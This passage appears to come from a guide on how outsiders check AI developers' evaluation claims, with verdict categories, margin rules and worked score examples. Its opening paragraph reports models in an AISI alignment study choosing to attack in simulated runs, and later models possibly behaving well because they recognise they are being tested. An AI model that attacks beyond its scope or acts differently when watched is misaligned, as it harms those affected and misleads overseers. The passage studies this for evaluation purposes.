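Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where that was easier. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often, so they may be better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

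AISI (2026) presents the investigation as a study of how alignment failures contributed to the incident. It was not a fully independent check, because AISI was examining its own exercise, shared its findings with Anthropic along the way, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. But AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

### Five verdicts

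The outsider has to use results like these to reach a verdict on each claim. Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes, and most have a counterpart in the Eve study.

| Verdict | When to use it | Counterpart in the Eve study |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The result holds with the developer's stated settings | Reproducible |
| Confirmed under other conditions | The result holds with a different scaffold, prompt or budget | Robust |
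| Not confirmed | The re-run was too weak or too imprecise to decide | No significant change |
| Contradicted | A sound re-run gives a result that the claim rules out | Significant change in the opposite direction, in the original cell line |
| Not testable | The wording, the missing details or the lack of access prevents a fair test | A statement about a drug that nobody sells |

When the claim is a score, the re-run confirms it if the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin, and contradicts it if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the re-run does not confirm the claim. A re-run can therefore confirm a claim even when the difference between its score and the published one is statistically significant, provided that the difference is too small to matter.

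The choice of margin can decide whether a re-run confirms a score. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the benchmark's team measured 83.1% in Claude Code, give or take about 2 points. Even if Anthropic's figure is exact, the difference could be from −3.2 to 0.8 points. Assuming that Anthropic used the same settings, this result confirms the score with a margin of 4 points but narrowly fails to confirm it with a margin of 3. The team's 80.4% in Terminus 2 would not confirm the score with either margin.

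A score and the conclusion drawn from it need separate verdicts. For GPT-5.4, an outsider might confirm that METR's tasks and automatic scoring give a time horizon of about 13 hours, but contradict the claim that the model can honestly complete tasks of that length half the time. If a model recognised a safety test, a re-run might confirm that it behaves well in the test but not that it behaves well in use.

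The final report should give the number of claims with each verdict. Suppose an outsider examines 50 claims and confirms 20, confirms 5 under other conditions, fails to confirm 8, contradicts 2 and finds 15 not testable. The developer could say that 25 of the 35 testable claims, or 71%, were confirmed, although that is only half of the 50 claims examined.
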